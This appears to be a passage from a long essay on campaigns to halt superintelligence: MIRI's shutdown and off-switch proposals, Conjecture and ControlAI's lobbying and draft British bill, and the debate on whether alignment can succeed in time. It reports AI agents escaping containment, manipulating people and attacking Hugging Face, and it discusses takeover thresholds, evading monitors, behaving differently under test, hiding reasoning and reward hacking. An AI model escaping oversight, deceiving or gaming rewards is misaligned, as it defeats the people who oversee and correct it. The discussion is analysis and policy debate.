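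He called policy efforts of this kind "very unlikely to save us", but said every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. Someone can reasonably choose a plan they expect to fail if the alternatives look worse. Suppose they think alignment research has a 1% chance of succeeding in time, and that there is a 3% chance governments will agree to a halt. They would have reason to campaign for a halt while expecting to lose. Someone who is just as afraid of an unaligned superintelligence, but gives the research a 30% chance, would have reason to do research instead.

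An exchange in the comments on the update, on the forum LessWrong, supports this reading. One reader worried that MIRI would lose its credibility on everything else if alignment research appeared to advance over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI stressed the difficulty of alignment because it believed alignment was difficult, and that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time.

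### A dissent in the footnotes

Bourgon also included a colleague's disagreement in a footnote signed "Lisa", probably Lisa Thiergart, the only Lisa Bourgon thanks for help with the update. She agreed that MIRI could contribute in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought its longer-term advantage over other organizations was research, and she wanted it to hire more people for empirical work.

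Thiergart wanted research that regulators could use, especially on safety standards and how to base rules on meaningful measurements. She thought technical arguments addressed to government scientists, regulators and laboratory managers were scarcer and more useful than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. She also thought changing minds in the laboratories and building an academic consensus was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

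Almost three years later, no government has halted frontier development, so she was right not to count on quick success, which MIRI had not promised either. MIRI has also moved some way toward her position by setting up a technical governance team that works on how governments could monitor and limit AI development.

### What people would do with the time

MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and Bourgon wrote that never building it would be "an enormous tragedy." But regulators may find it hard to tell when it has become safe to resume development.

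To get around this, Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to create AGI from scratch and instead work on making people more intelligent, either by enhancing their brains or by whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He expected this to be much less dangerous and thought its success would be much easier to check. He and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt alignment with its present abilities and should leave the problem to smarter successors. Others at MIRI had more hope in present-day researchers.

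This is the least developed part of the program. Nobody can emulate a human brain, and existing methods of imaging brains are nowhere near detailed enough. An emulated person who thought thousands of times faster than everyone else could also seize power or make a catastrophic mistake, although they would begin with human values. The proposal also affects how long a halt has to last. A single breakthrough could end the halt early if the requirement is a convincing theory of alignment, but waiting for a more intelligent generation of people would probably take decades.

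### "Shut it Down", or at least install an off switch

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out the institute's objective in its *2024 Communications Strategy*. The objective was to "Shut it Down", which meant convincing the major powers to end the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. MIRI believed that nothing less would prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity.

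Duleba declined advice to be more diplomatic and ask only for what politicians could already imagine granting. She expected ordinary bargaining to weaken any law until it was ineffective, and thought politicians would pass strong enough laws if, and only if, they understood that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. Other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and she claimed that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She gave no names or numbers, so nobody can check this claim.

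Events since then partly support her. The Sanders–Casar pause, which could end without anyone having solved alignment, looks a lot like the compromise she feared. However, people on both the left and right of American politics signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which did not require them to believe that everyone would otherwise die. Support for strong laws may therefore depend less on MIRI's full argument than Duleba thought.

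She also decided that her team would not organize protests, although some staff joined them in their own time. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because she thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones. The team wanted a public spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already stretched. It planned a website for newcomers, a short book and a long online reference.

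Besides calling for a shutdown, MIRI made what Duleba called a less dramatic request, that governments and laboratories build an off switch. This would consist of international controls on compute strong enough to halt any dangerous AI project, with quick procedures for using them. In January, Bourgon had called this the best goal while a moratorium lacked political support. People who disagree about the danger can support an off switch. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% might want one for the same reason that people buy fire insurance. Building it would also complete much of the work needed for a halt, because governments would have to find out where the chips are and agree on who may inspect them.

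An off switch only helps if someone uses it in time, and MIRI's account of the danger gives reasons to doubt that anyone would. *The Problem* argues that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, that even clear evidence of danger might not produce the political will for an international halt, and that shutting AI down will become more expensive as economies come to depend on it. If this is right, governments could have a working off switch but never see evidence that convinced them all to use it. The off switch is therefore a sensible second choice for MIRI, but a poor substitute for a shutdown.

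### From *The Problem* to the book

In *The Problem*, the institute put the risk of extinction above 90% if nobody intervenes. Its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They asked that nobody build superintelligence, at least until there was a scientific consensus that people could do it without destroying themselves. They thought money would not shorten the wait much, because too few experts could tell a working alignment method from a fatal one. They also wrote that catastrophe "can be averted via a sufficiently aggressive policy response", but they called policy work very unlikely to succeed because they doubted that governments would respond that aggressively.

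When MIRI posted the piece on LessWrong in August 2025, some of the criticism came from people who were also worried about AI. One critic thought it relied on a sudden leap from weak AI to overwhelming AI. The critic thought that if systems stayed near human level for about three years first, people could use them for safety work, and a takeover would be about three times less likely. A contributor to the piece replied that the real question was whether effort does more good improving humanity's odds during such a window, if it comes, or steering toward a pause.

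Yudkowsky replied that there would still be a first critical try even if progress were slow. He doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions found on weaker systems would still work on a system strong enough to kill everyone, and thought that two-thirds would not be enough anyway. But he granted that if a couple more years of testing would produce a solution, the world could perhaps gain those years through something less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. His demand for a shutdown therefore depends on a technical judgment about how much time alignment needs, as well as on the stakes.

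In the policy chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 unless an international body monitored them, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. They set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of that period, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight of them running constantly at full speed would need about forty years to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause applies. Manufacturers commonly sell these chips in servers of eight, so even a university department with two such servers would need monitoring.

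*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI methods. Yudkowsky's op-ed had proposed lowering the ceiling on compute as algorithms improved. Restricting the research itself is harder to reconcile with academic freedom. The book repeats the 2023 demand that governments be ready to bomb unregistered datacenters even at the risk of nuclear war, on the grounds that a datacenter could kill more people than nuclear weapons could.

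### The institute in 2026

According to MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024, the institute had reserves for about two more years, and it held a fundraiser in 2025. In the discussion of that fundraiser, one employee thought the institute had judged the chances of its past projects fairly accurately, and that small, clear projects had succeeded more often than large or vague ones. A worldwide shutdown is a clear project but a very large one. By then the technical governance team had written a report on four scenarios for how governments might handle AI, and it has since drafted a treaty.

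MIRI still wants a shutdown and now cites new incidents. On September 16, 2026, the first anniversary of the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, well before the July attack on Hugging Face. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent manipulated people. OpenAI gave what the three regard as a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that the events were much worse than the company had implied.

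These incidents are roughly the kind Bourgon had in mind in 2024, when he wanted policy groundwork ready for a serious but survivable disaster. The off switch MIRI had asked for did not exist when they happened, and OpenAI decided for itself how far to slow its training. Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), which the news site Zeteo published on September 15 paired with an essay by a skeptic, argued that people must heed the warning signs immediately.

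In October, Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026) reported that Soares, now MIRI's president, thought AI could cause human extinction within a decade and was calling for limits on advanced AI development. He had contributed nothing to his retirement account for ten years, although the headline suggests he had only just stopped. This apparently began around 2016, when MIRI still worked mainly on theoretical alignment research and was not asking any government to stop AI development.

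## How Conjecture and ControlAI came to campaign for a ban

MIRI called for a shutdown after two decades of research. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour came to a similar position in less than three years through Conjecture, a London start-up. They founded it with Sid Black to solve alignment, and planned to pay for the research partly by selling products. According to the company's entry on the EA Forum, it opened in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, most of them from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away. Investors included the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside review of the company, puts its venture funding at $10 million.

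Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Conjecture* that most of the company's efforts in its first eight months had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The interpretability team had proposed studying regions of a network's activity, called polytopes, instead of single neurons, and found that polytopes mix fewer unrelated concepts. But the team could not say how to use this to understand a model better. A popular essay on models as "simulators" hadn't helped experienced researchers. Refine, a program for five independent researchers, had failed to produce the radically different research plans the founders wanted.

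Eight months is a short time to make progress on a problem this hard, and the founders counted only results that would make people say "woah, that really works". Most young research groups would fail that test. Their verdict therefore shows how urgent they thought the problem was, but is weak evidence about whether alignment research can succeed.

In 2022, Conjecture's approach was still hardly political. Conjecture (2022) admitted that it had at first dismissed coordination as hopeless but had changed its mind, because other alignment laboratories had been keener to cooperate than expected and many machine-learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for worrying about alignment. Coordination meant workshops, public debates and conversations with those researchers, and the company still aimed to solve alignment.

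### AI that thinks the way people do

Conjecture announced a new plan in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) to build systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would reproduce the steps of human reasoning, without copying a brain, in whatever software suited them, as long as no unexplained computation went on in the background. Conjecture called such computation "Magic", which covers most of modern machine learning, and wanted engineers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it.

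Conjecture wanted to know a system's limits in advance, because people were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Engineers who understood each part of a system could keep the whole within roughly human abilities. Laws and institutions already cope fairly well with humans, and they rest on the unstated assumption that nobody can do vastly more than a person can. Conjecture's test was that an arrangement that works with people in it should work much the same after these systems replace them. Careful users could then have the systems work on aligning a superintelligence.

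Conjecture conceded that a careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster, and that its approach was a slower way to reach AGI. It compared the approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of specialized human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself. LessWrong readers disagreed about whether the plan was worth trying. One commented on *Cognitive Emulation* that a small organization does the most good by making pieces that others can use, as Conjecture had in interpretability, whereas this plan would matter only if the company were extraordinarily successful. Another replied that since hardly anyone knows how to do alignment, a proposal that is truly different and not obviously bad deserves credit.

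As the Deep Blue comparison suggests, a safer method that is slower and weaker protects nobody if other companies keep using the faster one. Conjecture believed those companies were racing, and withheld the technical details of its plan for that reason. The plan could work only with an enormous lead, which a company with $10 million was not going to get, or with something to hold the others back. This is probably one reason its people turned to legislation, although in February 2023 they said only that researchers should learn all they could from existing systems before pushing the frontier further.

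The company later turned the idea into a commercial offering. On a web page also titled *Cognitive Emulation*, it promised to automate business tasks by assembling AI from components and using language models sparingly. It has not announced a human-level system of the kind it described in 2023.

### One circle of people

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who had worked on strategy and policy at Conjecture, started ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. That October he and two co-authors proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on development by anyone else.

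In autumn 2024 Leahy, Alfour and Chris Scammell, who had all signed Conjecture's retrospective, wrote *The Compendium* with Miotti and Adam Shimi, who had run Refine. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and now directs ControlAI's American work. The two organizations have different legal forms and do different work, but they should probably count as one independent voice in favor of a ban.

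### Twenty years, then a different kind of AI

Miotti and three colleagues published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. It is a plan in three phases, which they numbered from zero:

| Phase | Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Safety | Keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years | Bans on superintelligence, on AI that improves AI, on AI that can break out of its environment, and on "unbounded" AI; licenses for large training runs |
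| 1. Stability | Keep rivalry between countries from destroying the controls | A treaty, an international commission to monitor it, a tribunal, and a joint laboratory |
| 2. Flourishing | Build powerful AI that people can control | A science that can measure and predict intelligence; AI that is safe by design |

Countries would start phase 0 on their own, without waiting for a treaty. The 20 years are the paper's estimate of how long strict controls could hold off superintelligence, so nothing banned would automatically become legal when they ended.

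*A Narrow Path* would prohibit particular dangerous properties, let weaker and more specialized systems continue, and give humanity something to build during the wait, whereas a plain moratorium stops training above some limit and leaves open what happens next. In phase 1, the joint laboratory would do advanced work that private companies could not, an idea that builds on Miotti's consortium. MIRI had a different plan for this period, in which Soares wanted to make people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Miotti and his colleagues expect ordinary scientists to solve it, given enough time and good institutions.

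An AI is bounded if its developers can tell beforehand what it will and won't be able to do, which is what cognitive emulation was supposed to achieve. Nobody can do this for today's large language models, so a literal ban on unbounded AI would prohibit the ordinary way of building them, even at sizes that a six-month pause above GPT-4 would have allowed. A regulator who interpreted the ban loosely would be relying on compute limits and licenses, as most other proposals do.

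### Why the companies race

*The Compendium* came out a few weeks later. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote that most of its points were familiar, but that nobody had put the whole worldview in one place. It covers the state of AI, its dangers, safety research, governance, the race between companies, and what readers can do.

*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, blames the AGI race on "ideologically motivated companies". By their account, the founders of the AGI companies wanted to create a utopia of their own design, and big technology firms backed them and then joined in to protect their monopolies. Others took part because they think all technological progress is good, because they want machines to succeed humanity, or because they wanted to make money, and governments were the last to join.

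Yudkowsky's op-ed, by contrast, described researchers as caught in a trap, and such people might welcome a rule that let them all out. If Leahy and colleagues are right, the leading companies want to win and will resist or weaken such a rule. Both accounts support legislation over voluntary promises, but they imply different behavior from the companies while legislators are writing it. The history supports a mixture of the two. DeepMind and OpenAI announced that they were trying to build general AI years before there was any money in it, which fits the ideological account. Google's rush to release products after ChatGPT looks much more like ordinary competition.

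*The Compendium* concludes that safety research is nowhere near solving alignment, and that most of it tests or patches models without showing how to control a system smarter than its makers. This is a much larger claim than the founders made about Conjecture in 2022. One LessWrong reader objected that *The Compendium* defines alignment modestly, as steering AI toward the goals that a person or group intends, and then treats it as something far broader. The objection matters because a broader target makes it easier to show that research is failing. A laboratory might learn to make a model follow its instructions reliably and still fall far short of what *The Compendium* requires.

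Leahy and colleagues also reject what they call the reactive approach, in which governments wait for AI to cross a dangerous threshold before acting. They argue that people dispute a threshold most fiercely when a system reaches it. Their example was OpenAI's o1, because people had questioned reports that it was deceptive. A reader replied that these doubts were reasonable, since the evaluators were testing what the model could do and had prompted the deception themselves. Leahy and colleagues promised to reread the evidence and said they would probably change the wording. Their general point has held up fairly well since, because no government had a threshold in place when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

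### The missing last section

Readers who accept all this learn that they can help through civic action, communication and coordination, for example by contacting politicians and talking to the people around them. One sympathetic commenter found the ending awkward because, after an argument that this was the most important issue in the world and that nearly everyone was approaching it wrongly, the advice seemed to be to post on Twitter and talk to friends. The commenter asked whether anyone should really leave a good research job for that, and suggested more ambitious work helping governments understand the risk.

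One author replied that they had cut a closing section because they couldn't make its point well enough before their deadline. The section would have explained how these actions would together prevent extinction. The author sketched an answer for the commenter and said that a second version should include bigger projects.

Without that section, the published case is missing its last step. Letters to politicians would prevent extinction only if many lawmakers changed their minds, their countries passed bans, and the countries that hold most of the advanced chips joined them, all before anyone built a superintelligence. Leahy and colleagues argue that research is not on track, but they do not show that campaigning is. Grace had asked in 2022 for this kind of even treatment of the two approaches. Someone could accept everything they say about the danger and still think that a technical breakthrough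 was the better bet.

Other readers disputed the argument for danger itself, which rests partly on the idea that powerful entities control weaker ones. One critic pointed out that generals could overthrow most governments but rarely try, and that a small driver controls a very large truck. The critic thought a powerful AI might also have controls that people could operate. Another reader answered that a coup is hard because the plotters have to coordinate, and officers who received the order would report their superiors. But an AI can run as millions of copies with the same training, so it may not face that obstacle. This is a good reply to the point about coups, but it does not settle whether the copies would attempt one.

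A marketing-minded reader advised the authors to admit early how crazy the claim sounds to most people. They declined, because hedging would make them seem less certain than they were. The harshest critic predicted that the document would not persuade anyone who didn't already agree. He or she also told the authors that they lacked the political strength to get what they wanted, citing PauseAI protests that drew fewer than a dozen people.

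### Meetings with lawmakers

ControlAI has since done much better than that critic expected, at least with politicians. It wrote to every British lawmaker, asked for meetings, and described the extinction risk bluntly. In March, ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and that about half of those in the UK went on to support the campaign. It also reported that 30,000 people had used its tools to send American and British politicians more than 160,000 messages. It did this with fewer than 15 staff. By May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* also lists more than 30 Canadian lawmakers among the supporters.

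These numbers are limited evidence of wider support, because lawmakers who accept a meeting are more likely than others to be interested, and 93 is about 6% of the two Houses of Parliament. The British statement's demands are also weaker than ControlAI's. Its signatories call superintelligence a threat to national and global security and want binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which a supporter of licensing could sign without wanting a ban. The Canadian text goes further and, according to the AI Governance Tracker, calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence.

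The evaluation *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compared the campaign with eight other British ones, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote, on how fast each recruited politicians, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. It concluded that giving ControlAI more money was likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the extinction risk seriously. The measures are sensible, but a campaign can recruit politicians quickly and still lose the vote.

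The campaign also has a theory of how a ban would come about, which fills in some of what *The Compendium* left out. Informed politicians and voters would press their governments to prohibit superintelligence at home. A coalition of those governments would then use inspections and sanctions against the rest, as countries have done to limit nuclear weapons. ControlAI thinks middle-sized countries could help start this. It has shown that the first step is possible in Britain, but it has not yet shown anything comparable for the later steps.

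Supporters opened two House of Lords debates on the subject in January 2026. On January 8 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing about an MI5 warning that autonomous AI might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On January 29 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked for plans for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, January 29, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister, opened her reply with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*). In March a supporter proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have recognized superintelligence as a threat in law.

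### The British bill

ControlAI then drafted its own law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. He told the Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, avoids the question of which humans an AI has to outperform, which causes so much trouble in the Sanders–Casar bill. A system counts as superintelligent if it could seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. No chatbot in use today meets that description. But nobody could safely build such a system to check whether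 it does, so most of the draft deals with what comes before superintelligence:

- Compute is a "precursor resource". Large providers would keep a register of who uses how much and for what purpose.
- "Precursor skills" are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, where the AI can do these without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data.
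- Automated AI research is a "precursor accelerant". Doing it intentionally would be a crime, with the same penalties as building superintelligence itself.

Those penalties include up to life imprisonment for individuals. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Having good intentions or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defense.

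If a company in London trained a better programming model and found that it had also become much better at breaking into computers by itself, the court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped, and a developer who had skipped the required precautions would struggle to argue otherwise. Because skill at programming carries over to hacking, this part of the draft could restrict general frontier training even though it contains no fixed compute limit. How much it restricted would depend on the regulations the Home Secretary wrote.

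The draft is also more precise about automated research than the American bill is. It prohibits research in which an AI determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, unless a person has specified or approved them before each major stage. A laboratory whose staff only read a weekly report afterwards would be committing an offense, but one whose manager approved each stage in advance might not be, even if the manager barely looked at it. ControlAI closed this loophole for precursor skills, where "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but not for automated research.

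Ministers could order a developer to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the developer had not broken the law. They would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting about it every six months. The draft contains no end date and no test that a safe superintelligence could pass, so unlike *A Narrow Path* it leaves a later Parliament to decide what comes afterwards. The draft would not cover work that a company does entirely abroad.

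On September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This request is a better measure of support for a ban in Parliament than the 125 signatures. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. Even some of Sobel's own work points to a broader law. On September 14 his committee called for a single AI regulator and for protections that cover the whole supply chain (UK Parliament, 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

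The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for November 13. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Bills without government backing usually have little chance of passing and often serve to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

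Miotti (2026) made the argument in *TIME* on September 23, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in Washington. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* calls on governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". MIRI's Bourgon had wanted groundwork ready for a survivable disaster, but Miotti argues that nobody should count on one, as *The Compendium* does in its case against reactive governance. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, and the British government still opposed the ban.

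## The argument that alignment research cannot succeed in time

MIRI's researchers and the founders of Conjecture both worked on alignment before they turned to politics, and both concluded that research would not finish before somebody built a superintelligence. MIRI gives the fullest version of the reasoning in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky's replies to critics fill in much of the rest. Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

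1. Superintelligence may arrive within years.
2. The understanding that people would need to align it is much further off.
3. Results from weaker systems do not reliably carry over to a superintelligence, and the first critical try leaves no chance to correct a mistake.
4. Training shapes what a system does, but it cannot confirm what the system is aiming at.
5. Using AI systems to do the research would not close the gap, and neither would a crash program.

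If all five hold, alignment research done alongside unrestricted frontier development will probably come too late. Several people who take the danger seriously reject one or more of them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings, replied to *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published the same month. It lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and a larger number of disagreements. Other researchers took up the dispute in 2025 in the comments on *The Problem*.

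### How soon, and how suddenly

Premise 1 does not require anyone to be sure of a date. MIRI argues that AI progress has no natural reason to stop at the human level. Evolution could not enlarge the human brain much further without widening the birth canal, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

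MIRI also wrote that once AI has a skill at all, it vastly outstrips every human at it immediately or very soon afterwards. Critics in the comments objected, and a defender of the essay conceded that the claim was hyperbole. Chess programs took about forty years to go from roughly human to clearly superhuman play, and Go programs took about eight. The defender suggested a milder claim, that people can usually compete for at most a handful of years after machines reach professional level.

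Christiano accepted premise 1 almost entirely. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, possibly months, and he saw no technical barrier near the human level. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how this would happen. Yudkowsky imagined a system that becomes smart enough to improve itself and then races ahead, whereas Christiano expected AI systems to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it, with no special threshold.

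Reports since then have differed on this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. A month later, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Neither finding describes an overnight leap, but a doubled pace would make it much harder to study each generation of models in the time available. The two sides mostly agree that the date could be near, but disagree about whether people will first have several years with systems of roughly human ability. Much of the dispute over premise 3 depends on that question.

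### How far off the understanding is

MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. It divides the problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting a chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers need not worry about choosing the wrong goal until they can reliably give a system any particular one. It also cites people inside AI companies, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who in 2024 called it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

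Much of the pessimism about how long alignment will take comes from MIRI's two decades of work, which Christiano thinks is weak evidence. Society has spent very little effort on alignment, and he doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. MIRI looked for a formula for corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct or switch off a system, and did not find one. Christiano thinks this failure is little evidence about whether corrigible systems are possible. He also accused Yudkowsky of concluding that research on a method will not help because the method does not solve the problem right away, when later researchers could change the details until it worked.

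Christiano is right that one small group's failure cannot show that a problem needs generations. But he also concluded that nobody knows how hard alignment is, which is not very reassuring if superintelligence may be close. If the work could take anywhere from five to a hundred years and superintelligence arrived in five, research would finish late over most of that range. Christiano also granted that no current plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision, and that nobody had picked alignment because it looked solvable, as researchers in other fields often pick their problems. These points support a weaker version of Premise 2, that the understanding may well arrive after the technology. That makes research risky to rely on, but it does not support MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction.

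### The first critical try

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims in his idea of a first critical try. The first is that people have to get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal. The second is that they can learn nothing useful about alignment from failures before then. Christiano accepted the first and rejected the second. He argued that researchers can build small models that fail in instructive ways, and can set standards for interpretability that current methods do not meet. He also saw no need for a single large jump from weak systems to strong ones, since developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow.

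He worried that nobody has to do any of this work. A company can probably sell valuable products without solving alignment, so skipping the work will not hurt its business until it is too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder for science.

Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raised a related objection. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks why developers could not adjust alignment as they go if AI becomes stronger gradually. Only a sudden leap to overwhelming ability, called "foom" on the forum, would seem to prevent this. Yudkowsky had already answered under *The Problem*, in a reply to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can trust them.

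Suppose a city raises a dragon that will one day be strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city. Its keepers can learn a great deal while it is young, but once it is that strong, everything they have learned must hold for an animal nobody has handled before. This is true whether the dragon matures in a day or in ten years. It is also true if the city has a hundred dragons with different owners and growth rates, because the keepers must still be right about the dangerous ones using only what they learned from dragons too weak to kill them.

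Shlegeris agreed that no plan removes all the risk, but he denied that the dragon story shows the risk is high. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. Anyone who argues that a safety method will fail once AI could take over has to say what changes at that point and why the change would break the method.

He then separated two thresholds, the point at which AI systems start plotting against people and the point at which they could win. If plotting starts long after AI has become better than people at everything, people can use extremely capable AI systems that are not plotting to work on alignment. If it starts long before, people can catch weak plotters, try remedies and see which ones work. Testing would fail to help only if the two thresholds fell close together, and he saw no strong reason why they should. Human beings, for example, are smart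 enough to plot against each other, but one person can rarely overpower everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied by supposing that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. In his example, researchers notice early signs of twelve, and they are clever enough to imagine six more and produce them on purpose. They don't foresee the other six, and if those break a third of the solutions, everyone dies.

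The argument assumes that every solution has to work. If 18 known problems each have a solution with an independent two-thirds chance of working, the chance that all 18 work is less than one in a thousand. Even at 95% each, it is only about 40%. Another commenter objected that sensible people would build defenses that back each other up. Suppose three monitors watch for signs of treachery, any one of them can trigger a shutdown, and each independently works two-thirds of the time. All three would fail in only one case in 27.

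The second calculation is much more reassuring, but it holds only if the monitors fail for unrelated reasons. The same few researchers would probably design all three and share blind spots, and a system trying to get past them would look for a weakness they had in common. Still, Yudkowsky gave no reason to assume that the whole effort fails if any one defense does. His two dozen changes are an illustration, not an estimate, so the calculation shows what the disagreement is about but doesn't settle it.

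Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with an analogy to a satellite. Engineers sometimes get a satellite right on the first launch because they can test it in conditions close to those in orbit. The commenter imagined a satellite that runs different software in "test mode" and "launch mode" and can be tested only in test mode. A superintelligence might resemble that satellite, because it could notice whether it had a real opportunity to take over. Researchers could stage fake opportunities to see what it does, but the commenter doubted that the fakes would be convincing enough.

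Toward the end of the exchange, Shlegeris and Yudkowsky were answering different questions. Shlegeris asked what careful researchers could learn if progress were gradual. He thought they would probably survive one more tenfold increase in effective computing power if they found ways to stop a model from cheating on its tasks and those methods kept working as models grew. But he expected real companies to be "wildly more reckless" than his imagined researchers. Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter what people could have discovered, because only what they actually notice can save them.

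Premise 3 is unproven as a claim about what science can do. It is much stronger as a forecast about companies in a hurry, and Shlegeris conceded a good part of that forecast. But if the problem is hurry, a slower pace and stricter rules might be enough to fix it, whereas a problem with the science could require a very long halt.

### Good behavior and hidden aims

Premise 4 explains why the adult dragon might differ from the young one. MIRI compares current AI training to taming a tiger. A trainer can teach a tiger not to attack, but this doesn't make the tiger care whether the trainer lives. The tiger has only learned to connect certain actions with the whip, and a slightly smarter tiger would realize that the threat would end if the trainer died. MIRI's second example is natural selection, which shaped people to pass on their genes. People ended up wanting sugar and fat, which served that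 purpose until junk food was invented.

Christiano agreed that many different motives would produce the same good behavior in training, including wanting only to keep influence. But he thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. If people carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expected those traits to last across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans then took over the breeding, he thought it would plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

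This makes alignment at around the human level look more achievable than the tiger analogy does. It gives no assurance about a superintelligence, which by definition is beyond the range where Christiano was confident. Bred animals also don't know what the breeder wants, whereas an AI that has read about its own training could work it out, so its good behavior would be harder to interpret.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as the chain of thought, which gives developers a source of evidence besides behavior. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, saw this as a rare opportunity because a monitor can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and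 that's good* reported that models were bad at shaping this text when instructed to, which made it harder for them to hide things there. Results since October have been less reassuring.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Google described the first of them on October 13, in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that passes the tests but does nothing else properly.

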